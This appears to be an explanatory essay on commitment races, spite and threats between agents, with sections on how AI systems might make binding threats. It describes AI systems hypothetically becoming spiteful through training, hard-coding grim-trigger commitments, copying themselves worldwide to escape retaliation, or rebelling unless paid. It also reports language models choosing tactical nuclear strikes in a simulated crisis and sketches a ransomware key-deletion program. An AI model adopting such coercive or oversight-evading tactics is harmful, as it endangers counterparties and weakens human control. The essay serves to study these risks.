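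There is also evidence that some people will harm others who have done nothing to them. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, an experiment published in PLoS ONE, gave participants repeated chances to harm anonymous people at no cost to themselves. The victims could not tell that anyone had chosen to harm them, so the harm could not serve as a threat or earn anyone a reputation. Most participants behaved consistently over time, and most choices were to do either no harm or as much as possible.

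The simple formula for spite predicts this pattern. If people lose nothing by harming somebody, anyone with an s above zero does best by causing as much harm as possible, and anyone with an s below zero does best by causing none. The experiment therefore shows that some people have spiteful preferences, but not how much they would give up to act on them, so someone who would harm a stranger when they lose nothing by it might still swerve in Chicken.

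People in experiments will also pay to punish someone who has wronged a third person. This could make vengefulness useful to a whole group, because an offender would have to fear bystanders as well as the victim. But Macé and colleagues note that researchers dispute how well these experiments reflect life outside the laboratory.

### Four ways training might produce spite

Macé and colleagues suggest four ways machine learning might give an AI system spiteful preferences. These are hypotheses about what training could select for, not findings about existing systems.

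Spite might arise as a commitment device, as it does among the drivers. Suppose developers train several systems together on tasks that resemble Chicken, and the systems learn to recognise which of the others would rather crash than yield. A system that wants the others to do badly would then win more concessions and score better, so training would reinforce that desire. The theory of hidden preferences suggests that this is much less likely if the systems cannot observe or infer what the others want.

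Spite might also directly help a system outscore its rivals, whether or not they respond to it. Suppose training keeps whichever system scores highest, and one system has 10 points while its rival has 11. If the first system gives up 1 point to reduce its rival's score by 5, it leads 9 to 6, so training keeps it. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, reducing a rival's score is as good as raising one's own. Training on many such games might give a system a preference for others doing badly, even when everyone could gain. For this reason, Macé and colleagues suggest judging systems on their absolute performance.

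A system could instead learn spite from people. If it learns by imitating people who often retaliate when this does them no good, a desire to retaliate would help it match their behaviour. The laboratory evidence suggests such examples would be easy to find. The system might also infer spite from behaviour that has another cause. Human negotiators often assume that one side can gain only at the other's expense, and a system that watched them turn down good deals for this reason might wrongly conclude that they wanted the other side to lose.

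Finally, a system might learn a disposition that is useful in training but turns into spite elsewhere. Suppose several systems learn to cooperate because each will punish any defection forever. If the threat works, nobody defects and the systems never carry out the punishment, so training can't correct it for being too harsh. The excess would appear only after a defection in the real world. Wanting to hurt defectors may also be simpler to learn than working out how much punishment each case requires. Macé and colleagues point out that human vengefulness has sometimes gone far beyond any obvious use, as in the belief that sinners deserve eternal torment, so the pressures that produce a desire for revenge may be a poor guide to how far it will go.

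## Which value systems make such commitments attractive

Evolution or training may shape an agent's values. When the agent later bargains, those values affect how confident it must be that the other side will give in before it commits to doing harm.

### Putting B's welfare into the sum

In the example with A and B, A demands something worth 10 and commits to doing 40 of harm to B, at a loss of 5 to itself, if B refuses. Suppose A counts each unit B gains or loses as w units of its own. If w is 0.2, A minds B's losses a fifth as much as its own. A negative w means A is spiteful, with w = −s, where s is the earlier measure of spite.

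If B gives in, A gains v and B loses v, which together are worth (1 − w)v to A. If B refuses, A loses c and B loses h, which together are worth −(c + wh) to A. A therefore gains by committing when p(1 − w)v is greater than (1 − p)(c + wh).

| A's weight on B's welfare (w) | Value to A if B gives in | Cost to A if B refuses | Chance of giving in that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 45 | No chance is high enough |
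| **0.5** | 5 | 25 | 83% |
| **0.2** | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| **0** | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| **−0.1** | 11 | 1 | 8% |

Most of the difference comes from the harm. Raising w from 0 to 0.2 lowers the value of success by only 2 but increases the loss from failure by 8.

When w is below −0.125, A wants to do the harm whatever B does, so a commitment to do it has no effect. To get anything out of B, A would have to commit not to do the harm if B gives in.

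### Indifference and concern

An agent with a w of zero wishes nobody ill, but also has no reason to keep its threats small. An example is a property developer who wants a street of houses for his shopping centre and has never thought about the people who live there. In the earlier example, raising the threatened harm from 40 to 100 increased a selfish A's expected gain by 0.75. If A has a w of 0.2, the same change reduces that gain by 0.75. Concern for others therefore gives an agent a reason to make milder threats as well as fewer.

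Caring about others also exposes a person to more threats. Suppose A demands 10 from B and can't hurt him, but can do 100 of harm to his brother. If B doesn't care about his brother, the threat is useless. If B minds his brother's losses a fifth as much as his own, the harm counts as 20 to him, and he should hand over the 10 if he thinks A is more than 50 per cent likely to carry out the threat. Someone who cares about A is also open to threats of self-harm, such as the toddler's threat to hold her breath.

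A caring agent's threats are harder to believe. After a refusal, an A with a w of 0.2 loses 13 by doing the harm, while a selfish A loses 5, so the caring A has more reason to back down. Macé and colleagues think that AI systems that seem less spiteful will probably get worse offers from their competitors. They expect the effect to be fairly small, because competitors may not know a system's values, or may already have made commitments that don't depend on them.

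An agent that cares about everyone may also make such a commitment. Suppose A counts B's welfare as much as its own, but could use what it demands to do 100 units of good for strangers. Success is now worth 100 − 10 = 90, and failure loses 5 + 40 = 45, so A gains by committing if B is more than one third likely to give in. This is the same threshold as when A cares only about itself. A's concern for B is not enough to stop it, so only a rule against threatening people could.

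### Retributivism

A retributivist thinks that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. In the model, a retributivist A's weight on B's welfare, w, depends on what B has done. Suppose w is 0 at first but falls to −0.1 if B refuses, because A regards the refusal as a wrong. A gains 10 if B gives in and loses 1 if B refuses and A does the harm, so A breaks even on the commitment if B gives in about 9 per cent of the time. If w instead falls to −0.2, A gains 3 by doing the harm, so it benefits whether or not B gives in, though it would still prefer that B did.

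The threats a retributivist can credibly make depend largely on what she counts as a wrong. Someone who thinks thieves deserve to suffer can make credible threats against thieves, but that belief gives her no special reason to hurt a neighbour who won't sell his field. Her retributivism therefore helps her deter people but not extort from them. If she also thinks a punishment should fit the offence, she will not want to threaten anything much harsher than the offence warrants.

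*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 study, argues that most people's desire for retribution is limited in two ways. They want to punish a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they don't want the suffering to be extreme or permanent. Ideological fanatics may abandon both limits. The study defines them as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. A fanatic may regard anyone who disagrees with him as a wrongdoer, so he can see almost any refusal as a crime.

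To find out how common extreme retributive views are, the researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves about what share of humanity deserves happiness or pain. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about making people suffer forever. The researchers counted those who agreed with a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves it.

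| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| **If hell doesn't exist, we should create it for all evil people** | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| **The world should have a system that makes deserving people suffer forever** | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| **I would create such a system if I could** | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7 per cent or more. Participants who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism and on several questions about fanaticism, but the correlations were modest (0.25 for sadism and 0.26 to 0.37 for fanaticism).

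These percentages are not good estimates for whole countries, because the participants came from online panels and were not representative. For example, 39 per cent of participants from one American panel were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 per cent from another. Many people also gave inconsistent answers. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of the sample met the criteria. Of those, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, but only about 11 per cent gave matching answers to the other two questions. Some may have clicked through quickly or seen hell as a deterrent. Under stricter criteria, which left 748 people, the results were similar but somewhat less retributive.

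The survey measures attitudes to punishment, not how people bargain. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to punish someone, and nobody made a demand. Someone who would send murderers to hell might never threaten anybody, or might give in at once when threatened. Still, the results suggest that a desire for extreme punishment is common enough to matter if people who have it become powerful.

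### Sacred values and honour

A person who holds a value sacred refuses to trade it for anything else, or even to compare the two. If what A demands is sacred to A, v becomes enormous. With a v of 1,000, a c of 5 and no concern for B, A gains by committing if there is more than half a per cent chance that B will give in. But if the same thing is sacred to B, no threatened harm will make B give in. A may then keep making threats in the faint hope that B will, and have to carry out every one.

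*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of the holy site in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and where the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands. Both sides want sovereignty over it, and those who hold it sacred will not agree to divide it or accept payment for it. Religious militants killed the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat and the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin for being willing to compromise. Such killings can make it harder for later leaders to back down, even if they hold nothing in the dispute sacred.

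Sacred values can also reduce c. If someone feels that the present situation already violates what is most sacred to them, they may think conflict could hardly make things worse. The study suggests that imperial Japan saw surrender as an unthinkable disgrace, and notes that it kept fighting after losing most of its navy and air force, and even after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. But Japan did surrender after a second bomb, so people may give up even a value they call sacred, though it can take a catastrophe to make them do so.

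What a sacred value requires matters at least as much as how firmly people hold it. Someone who holds human rights sacred mainly needs others not to kill or torture people, which is compatible with most of what others want. A sacred rule against harming innocent people would even stop an agent from making many threats, however much it would gain from them.

Macé and colleagues list an excessive concern for honour or status among the preferences that might make conflict more likely, but they give no evidence for this, so the case rests on reasoning. If A would lose 8 in self-respect by dropping its threat and only 5 by carrying it out, it prefers to carry it out, which makes the threat credible. But if giving in would humiliate B, and this is as bad for B as losing another 25, B gives in only if it thinks A is at least 87.5 per cent likely to do the harm, compared with 25 per cent without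 the humiliation. Honour therefore makes threats easier to believe but harder to give in to. A demand made in private may succeed where the same demand would fail in public, because giving in privately is less humiliating.

An agent that wants to outrank B, like the managers paid to beat a rival firm, also acts as if its w were negative, even if it would be happy for B to be rich somewhere else.

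### Risk, and having enough

A threat is a gamble, so an agent's attitude to risk matters as well. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Such a system would rather have $40 for certain than a 50 per cent chance of $100. The proposal is meant to make it cheap to pay AI systems not to rebel. It does not deal with threats between bargainers, but the same mathematics can be applied to A and B.

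In the version Forethought recommends, an agent with wealth x has a utility of 1 − e^(−αx), where a larger α means more aversion to risk. Such an agent is equally wary of a given gamble whether it is rich or poor. If A is selfish and has an α of 0.1, it needs B to give in 51 per cent of the time, instead of 33 per cent. If A is risk-seeking to the same degree, 19 per cent is enough. Risk-seeking therefore has much the same effect on A's decision as mild spite.

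For a victim, though, risk aversion is a weakness. B must choose between losing 10 for certain and risking a loss of 40. With an α of 0.1, B should give in if it thinks A is even 3 per cent likely to carry out the threat. Making everyone more risk-averse could therefore lead to either fewer threats or more, because threateners would need a higher chance of success, but victims would also be more likely to give in.

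An agent's behaviour when the stakes are low may be a poor guide to its behaviour when they are high. Forethought gives the example of an AI system that is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of $2,001. If it demanded $1,000 and stood to lose $500 by carrying out its threat, it would need about a one in three chance of success for the threat to be worth making, the same as a risk-neutral agent. If it demanded $10 million and stood to lose $5 million, it would need a chance of more than 99 per cent.

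A system can also be too risk-averse. Forethought notes that an extremely risk-averse system would prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. In bargaining, it would avoid threatening anyone who might resist, but it might still threaten weak parties for small sums.

Once an agent with modest wants has satisfied them, it has less reason to threaten anyone, because v is close to zero. An agent that is doing well also has more to lose. If A expects to gain 20 from future trade with B, and would lose this by harming B, then c rises from 5 to 25 and A needs B to give in 71 per cent of the time for the threat to be worthwhile. Forethought argues for paying AI systems on similar grounds, since a system with no prospect of getting what it wants has little to lose by rebelling.

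If an agent's wants are unlimited, v stays large however much the agent already has. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that moral wants tend to be harder to satisfy than selfish ones. Most people would presumably be happy with a galaxy or two, while a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, would see every unused galaxy as a waste. According to the paper, this is not a fault in itself, since anyone who really cares about others will care how many of them there are. But a generous agent, like the A that wanted to help strangers, can therefore have as strong a motive to threaten as a greedy one.

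### Values that people can satisfy together

The gain from a successful threat is what the threatener gets beyond what it could get by agreement. Suppose Ruth wants a hill for grazing and Sam wants the slate underneath it. If they cooperate, each can get almost everything they want, say 95 out of 100, so Ruth could gain only 5 more by threatening Sam. If the threat fails and she ends up 5 worse off by carrying it out, she needs a chance of success above 50 per cent for the threat to be worthwhile. If both want the hill for grazing and would otherwise split it evenly, a threat could gain her 50, and with the same possible loss she needs a chance of just over 9 per cent.

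The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom the fanaticism study cites, call values like Ruth's and Sam's "resource-compatible". In their example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to build a society with plenty of both. At the other extreme, no arrangement could have satisfied both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to eliminate.

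Some values conflict with what others want even when nothing is scarce. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls such preferences "fussy", and mentions a strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s that banned watching the Smurfs. People who only want to avoid the cartoon themselves have no conflict with those who like it, but people who want nobody to watch it have a demand to make of every household with a television. Fussy values therefore give an agent more occasions to threaten others, even if they don't make any single threat more valuable to the agent.

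### Calculating agents and fanatics

Kokotajlo's original argument was about pure consequentialists, which both make threats and give in to them. He now thinks that an agent that understands commitment races has good reason to stop being a pure consequentialist. He also doubts that many agents will start out that way unless somebody builds them that way, because evolution, culture and experience tend to leave agents with some defences against exploitation.

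One such defence is a fixed rule against doing anything the agent recognises as letting itself be exploited, whatever the consequences. The rule depends on the agent correctly judging what counts as exploitation. A clever opponent may find an exploitative demand that the agent doesn't recognise as one, and an agent that is too suspicious will turn down fair deals.

If enough agents have such defences, bullying stops being worthwhile. Suppose some of A's possible victims never give in, and the rest give in 80 per cent of the time. If A can't tell them apart and is indifferent to them, it gains by threatening them at random unless at least about 58 per cent of them never give in. For a mildly spiteful A, with a w of −0.1, the figure is about 90 per cent. Kokotajlo adds that bullies risk getting into a series of nasty fights, and that others may join forces against them, which would also raise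 c.

No number of defenders will deter an A with a w below −0.125, because it wants to do the harm anyway. Kokotajlo accepts that an agent that never gives in can still be hurt, even though it can't be exploited. The defence also relies on the bully noticing it and adjusting. A bully might instead reason like the defender, conclude that it will lose out if it compromises with stubborn people, and adopt a fixed rule never to accept less than it demands. To keep to this rule when most people refuse, it would have to care very little about its own losses. Such indifference is unusual among people, but it is close to how the fanaticism study describes a fanatic.

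*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns about people who refuse to compromise, whereas Kokotajlo hopes that some kinds of refusal will protect agents. It argues that fanatics have more bargaining power because their threats are more credible. A threat to start a world war is easier to believe from a hateful fanatic than from the friendly prime minister of a democracy. But it also argues that fanatics' threats are more credible than their promises. If they think you are evil and deserve to suffer, you have little reason to believe they will leave you alone once you have given them what they want.

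The second point weakens the first. Suppose B thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of suffering the harm of 40 if it refuses a fanatic's demand, and a 70 per cent chance even if it gives in. Giving in reduces its expected loss from harm by 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the 10 it would have to hand over, so it refuses. Now suppose a less hateful A makes the same demand, and B puts these chances at 40 and 5 per cent. Giving in now reduces its expected loss from harm by 0.35 × 40 = 14, so it hands over the 10. The fanatic's threat was more than twice as credible, but it failed because he could not credibly promise to spare B if it gave in.

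The study's historical examples are mainly about promises. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union small islands, partly, it seems, because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Two years later, Germany invaded the Soviet Union despite their non-aggression pact. These cases show that such regimes' promises could be worthless, but not that people found their threats more believable than other governments' threats. The study also finds that fanaticism helped cause eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, but many of the victims died because somebody wanted them dead, not because they had refused a demand.

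The study suggests only briefly that fanatics are more likely to use hostile bargaining tactics, and it calls their effect on commitment races unclear. It points out that the conflict between Finland and the Soviet Union was the opposite of a commitment race. They fought partly because Stalin could not bind himself to leave Finland alone, whereas agents in a race fight because they have bound themselves too firmly. A fanatic may have both problems, since he can easily commit to hurting people but not to sparing them.

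The two views are compatible, because making threats is different from resisting them. A pure consequentialist makes threats but doesn't resist them. An agent with Kokotajlo's defences resists threats and may or may not make them. A fanatic does both, because he will use any means to get what he wants and regards compromise as betrayal. Unlike pure consequentialists, two fanatics with opposing sacred aims may fight even if each knows in advance exactly what the other will do.

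Firmness alone therefore doesn't make a rule dangerous. A rule against paying blackmailers requires nothing of people who don't blackmail anyone, while a rule that everybody must worship the same way or be killed threatens anyone who wants to worship differently.

### Mistaken beliefs

An agent's beliefs can lead it to make the same threats as spite would. Suppose B will give in only 10 per cent of the time. A mildly spiteful A, with a w of −0.1, needs only an 8 per cent chance of B giving in, so it commits. An indifferent A that knew this would not commit, because it would lose 3.5 on average. But if it wrongly believes that B is 50 per cent likely to give in, it expects to gain 2.5 and makes the same commitment. B can't tell from the threat alone which kind of agent made it.

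If B can prove before A commits that it hardly ever gives in, the indifferent A will drop its plan, but the spiteful A will go ahead. Evidence of B's resolve therefore helps against overconfidence but much less against spite.

Fanatics may be hard to correct even when their mistake is about facts. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of ISIS, which set out in 2014 to conquer Iraq and Syria with a budget of perhaps $2 billion, against a coalition backed by the United States, which spends hundreds of billions on its military. People who believe that God or history guarantees their victory will overestimate their chances, and those who think it sinful to doubt this will not revise the estimate when they start losing. By contrast, the paper's hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" holds Nazi beliefs but is willing to change his mind in response to evidence. He might still make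 terrible threats, but one could at least hope to talk him out of them.

The table shows how each feature affects an agent that is considering a threat and an agent that is facing one.

| Feature | What it changes | In the agent making the threat | In the agent facing the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indifference to others** | Sets w to zero | No reason to limit the harm it threatens | Ignores threats against other people |
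| **Concern for others** | Raises w | Fewer and milder threats, unless they serve a larger good | Threats against other people work too |
| **Retributivism** | Makes w negative towards wrongdoers | More credible threats against people it thinks guilty | More likely to hit back at an extortionist |
| **Sacred values** | Make v enormous, and sometimes c negligible | Threatens even when success is unlikely | Won't give up what it holds sacred |
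| **Honour** | Adds a cost to backing down or giving in | More credible threats | Gives in less, especially in public |
| **Unlimited wants** | Keep v large | Goes on threatening however much it has | Always minds losing more |
| **Having something to lose** | Raises c for a threatener and h for a victim | Fewer threats | Gives in more readily |
| **Risk aversion** | Makes large losses count for more | Needs better odds | Gives in more readily |
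| **Incompatible values** | Raise v, because agreement offers less | More to gain from threats | More to lose by giving in |
| **Fixed rule against being exploited** | Lowers p for anyone who threatens it | No direct effect | Gives in only if it fails to recognise exploitation |
| **Overconfidence** | Distorts beliefs about the other side | Threatens people who won't give in | Refuses when the threat is real |

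## What changes when the agents are AI systems

Schelling imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" made a promise binding. People and nations have no way of committing themselves that is as simple and binding, but computer programs may come closer. Other agents may be able to read a program's code, and the program can act when nobody is present to reconsider.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect people to have incentives to build AI systems that can make credible commitments, because such commitments often help agents cooperate. They add that agents with this ability are not yet widespread, so the concern about them is based mostly on reasoning rather than observed cases.

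### Code that others can read

Suppose A is a program that demands 10 units from B and will do 40 units of harm if B refuses. B can read the lines of A's code that determine what A does after a refusal, so it doesn't need to judge A's character. If nothing in the code lets A back down, B has good reason to believe the threat.

But B has to check that the code it has read is the code that will run. Hammond and colleagues point out that people may claim to be running one agent while running another, and suggest that cryptographic proofs could help. B also needs to know that nobody can replace the code or switch off the computer before A acts, and that A controls the means of doing the harm.

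Then B has to understand the code. This may be easy if A is ten lines long, but a large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers set by training, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do after a refusal. B could run a copy of A and refuse its demand, but this tests only the situations B thinks of, and A may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Hammond and colleagues say that agents reading each other's code has not yet had practical applications.

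A may also not want B to read all of its code. If the code shows that A would settle for 3, B will offer 3. A could show only the part that contains the threat, but then B can't rule out that a hidden part cancels it.

Checking also takes time. Suppose Ruth and Sam each have a program that will lock in a demand at a random moment in a ten-hour day, unless it has verified that the other program is locked in. If checking takes an hour, the chance that both lock in before either can verify the other's commitment is 19 per cent. If it takes a minute, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. But each program gains by being first, so both may lock in during the first minute, and then even a one-minute check is too slow. Faster checking therefore helps less if it also makes the agents commit sooner.

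### Successors and subagents

An agent that is too complicated to audit can build a simpler agent to carry out its threat. This is like Schelling's delegation, except that the agent can design the delegate. For example, a hacker who has encrypted a company's files could give the only key to a program that releases the key if the company pays by midnight and otherwise deletes it. The program could be short enough for the company to read all of it in a few minutes.

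Such a program can make promises credible as well as threats. Hammond and colleagues note that ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. Schelling's kidnapper had no comparable way to make his prisoner's promise of silence credible.

The company would still have to verify that the hacker hasn't kept another copy of the key. If he has, the company can let the deadline pass and then offer him a smaller sum. But proving that no copy exists is hard, and the hacker can gain by pretending there is none.

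Simple instructions are easy to audit but rigid. If a bank error delays the payment by a minute, the program deletes the key, even though the hacker and the company would both rather it waited. A smarter subagent could make an exception, but the company would find its behavior harder to predict and would have a reason to invent excuses.

An AI system that designs its own successor could bind that successor in a similar way. Other agents would then have to check the successor's instructions and make sure that it couldn't build a replacement that lacks those instructions.

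### Carrying out a threat without a human

A person who has to carry out a threat may relent. Suppose B thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that A's human operator would do the harm. That chance is too low to make B hand over the 10, but B would hand it over if a machine were certain to do the harm. A therefore has a reason to replace the operator with a machine, because the operator might show mercy.

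*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people find automated threats more believable. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version humans control the weapons, and in the other an AI system will launch them automatically.

In a survey of 800 members of the British public, those who read about the automatic system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. Twenty per cent of the first group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 per cent of the second. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used less emphatic wording. Automation still made the threat more credible, but had no statistically significant effect on willingness to defy it.

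Schwartz and Horowitz also surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who found the two threats about equally credible but were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated one. They suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down.

These surveys measured opinions about an imaginary crisis. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automatic system was switched on, but a real government might have to guess whether it was. Even the Soviet Dead Hand system left the last step to a person, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed authority to launch to an official in a protected bunker.

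### False alarms

An automatic response is only as reliable as the information that triggers it. Hammond and colleagues warn that even a threat meant to deter harmful behaviour could be disastrous if it removes humans from the decision, for instance if a nuclear submarine's warning system gives a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a computer error and didn't pass the warning on. A machine programmed to retaliate after such a warning would have started a nuclear war.

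The agent making the threat may not have enough reason to prevent such mistakes. Suppose B gives in to A's threat 80 per cent of the time, but A's device has a 10 per cent chance of doing the harm by mistake after B gives in. These mistakes lower A's expected gain only from 7 to 6.6, but raise B's expected loss from 16 to 19.2. B still does better by giving in, because it then loses 14 on average, compared with 40 if it refuses. A perfect sensor would therefore be worth at most 0.4 to a selfish A, though it would be worth far more if a false alarm could lead to nuclear retaliation.

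Leaving a human in charge does not always help. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

Hammond and colleagues also worry that irresponsible people could make disproportionate commitments, and that commitments could trigger one another. If A's system mistakenly attacks B, and B's system automatically retaliates against A and A's allies, a single false alarm could draw agents into the conflict that had no dispute with anyone.

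### Kokotajlo's reasons for expecting more threats

*The Commitment Races problem* gives five replies to the argument that advanced AI systems will seldom make brutal threats or get into ruinous fights because people today seldom do.

Kokotajlo first argues that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code. For example, it could adopt a "grim trigger", a policy of punishing a single offence forever. People can't become so committed at will. Even Inigo Montoya, the fictional swordsman who devotes his life to revenge, did so only after his father was murdered. But a system that can add a commitment to its code may also be able to remove it, so it would have to prevent itself from changing the code again. It would also need control over its own code, which developers may not give it. The argument applies better to the simple programs that people or AI systems can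 already write for a particular threat.

Kokotajlo also thinks AI systems will find it much easier to make their commitments credible, especially if they can predict each other's reasoning without communicating, because they then can't bluff. This greater credibility depends on solving the problems of verification. It would also help potential victims prove that they never give in to threats. It could therefore lead to fewer threats if agents read each other's code before committing, but to more collisions if they commit before reading it.

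A third reason is that some AI bullies, such as a system that has copied itself onto computers all over the world, may be harder to retaliate against than people. In the example with A and B, if this lowers A's loss from carrying out the threat from 5 to 1, A needs only a 9 per cent chance that B will give in, instead of 33 per cent. But a system that runs in one company's data centre may be easier to punish than a person, because the company can switch it off.

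The fourth reply is that concern for reputation may do less to stop AI systems from giving in to threats. A threat may be so devastating that avoiding the harm matters more to the victim than discouraging future threats, and a system may not believe there are other powerful agents who would bully it if it showed weakness. However, if thousands of copies of a system are negotiating at once and one gives in, it may reveal how to exploit the rest, so the system could have more reason than a person to stand firm. Reputation also depends on whether others can tell which agent they are dealing with. An agent that can start again under a new name has little reputation to lose, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues suggest giving agents unique identifiers.

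Finally, Kokotajlo observes that people sometimes make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially under anarchy, and says we should want AI systems to do so less often than people. This is a good reason to be careful, but it is not evidence that AI systems will make such threats or fight such wars more often than people do. The concern would be stronger if AI systems dealt with each other where no court or government could enforce agreements.

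The other four reasons show how advanced AI systems could become more dangerous bargainers, but not how likely this is. Training might also make AI systems spiteful, which is a further reason for concern that doesn't depend on their ability to make commitments.

### Programs that cooperate conditionally

Readable code could also let agents cooperate when they otherwise couldn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

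Simply binding herself to cooperate doesn't help Ruth, because Sam will defect and get 5. As a light-hearted example of a cooperative commitment that others can exploit, Hammond and colleagues give Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" deal, which some people blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy. Ruth should instead commit to cooperating only if Sam makes the same commitment. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) credits Kalai and colleagues (2010) with showing that commitments of this kind can make cooperation a stable outcome.

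This could become circular, with Ruth's program waiting for the result of Sam's while his waits for the result of hers. A simple solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If Ruth and Sam both submit this program, they get 3 each. If Sam submits anything else, Ruth's program defects and he gets at most 1.

The threat in such a program is not spiteful, because carrying it out is in Ruth's interest. Against a defector, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

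The program defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even by a blank line. Two well-meaning agents could therefore fail to cooperate, much like Kokotajlo's two systems with different definitions of bullying. A program that recognised more kinds of partner would avoid some of these failures, but it would have to predict what the other program will do.

A bully can use the same technique. Suppose Ruth and Sam are dividing 100. Ruth could write a program that takes 50 if Sam's program does the same, or one that takes 90 and destroys the whole 100 if Sam's program doesn't accept the remaining 10. If Sam reads her program before writing his own, he does best to accept whichever division she chose.

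### Learning agents with a commitment device

Zhu and colleagues built a device that can bind agents to cooperate but can't bind one agent alone to carry out a threat. In each round, every agent first proposes an action for itself. The agents then see all the proposals and decide whether to commit to the combined plan. If everyone commits, they must carry it out, and if anyone declines, they are all free to do as they like.

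The agents care only about their own rewards and learn by trial and error. Each considers how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. Zhu and colleagues prove that with this device, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes an equilibrium that is better for both players than any other. In experiments with several kinds of social dilemma, their agents learned faster and earned more than agents trained by other methods, including independent learners and agents that could transfer rewards to each other under contracts.

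These experiments are good evidence that selfish learning agents can use commitments to cooperate. But an agent would need the victim's consent to commit to harming anyone who refused its demand, so the experiments don't show what the agents would learn to do if they could commit to threats without that consent.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied threats between language models in a simulation called Project Kahn. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

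| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins against other models without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons** | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| **Games in which its action reached all-out nuclear war** | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The models also announced their intended actions, but these announcements were not binding, and the other side saw them only after choosing its own action. On average, the models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low, but most of its more aggressive actions went beyond what it had announced.

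Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing.

Being believed did not always prevent conflict either. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, but they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. There was only one game of each kind, but the contrast suggests that what an agent is prepared to do matters as well as whether others believe it.

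The simulation included accidents, which could make a nuclear-level action more extreme without the opponent knowing this was unintended. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. In one case, it had chosen a nuclear strike that it described as strictly limited to military targets. These accidents differ from false alarms because the model had already chosen a dangerous action.

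However, Project Kahn is not a good test of whether models will carry out threats that can no longer benefit them. Fighting reduced both sides' forces, but the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could therefore escalate to win, without spite or commitment. In some games, the instructions also encouraged boldness by telling one side that its opportunity might not come again.

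Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all the findings with confidence, and that newer models may behave differently. The deadlines also came with different crisis scenarios, so it is hard to be sure that the deadlines themselves made GPT-5.2 more aggressive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the simulations were in English, and cites an earlier study in which changing the scenario significantly affected models' responses.

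We can't infer from these games how often deployed AI systems would make or carry out threats, because deployed systems have different goals and instructions, and people may be able to stop them. None of the experiments described here let a language model bind itself to a threat and then made the model carry it out at a loss after it had failed, so they provide no direct evidence about how a model would use the ability to bind itself. A better test would let a model decide whether to lock in a threat before its opponent responds, and would ensure that the model could only lose by carrying it out.

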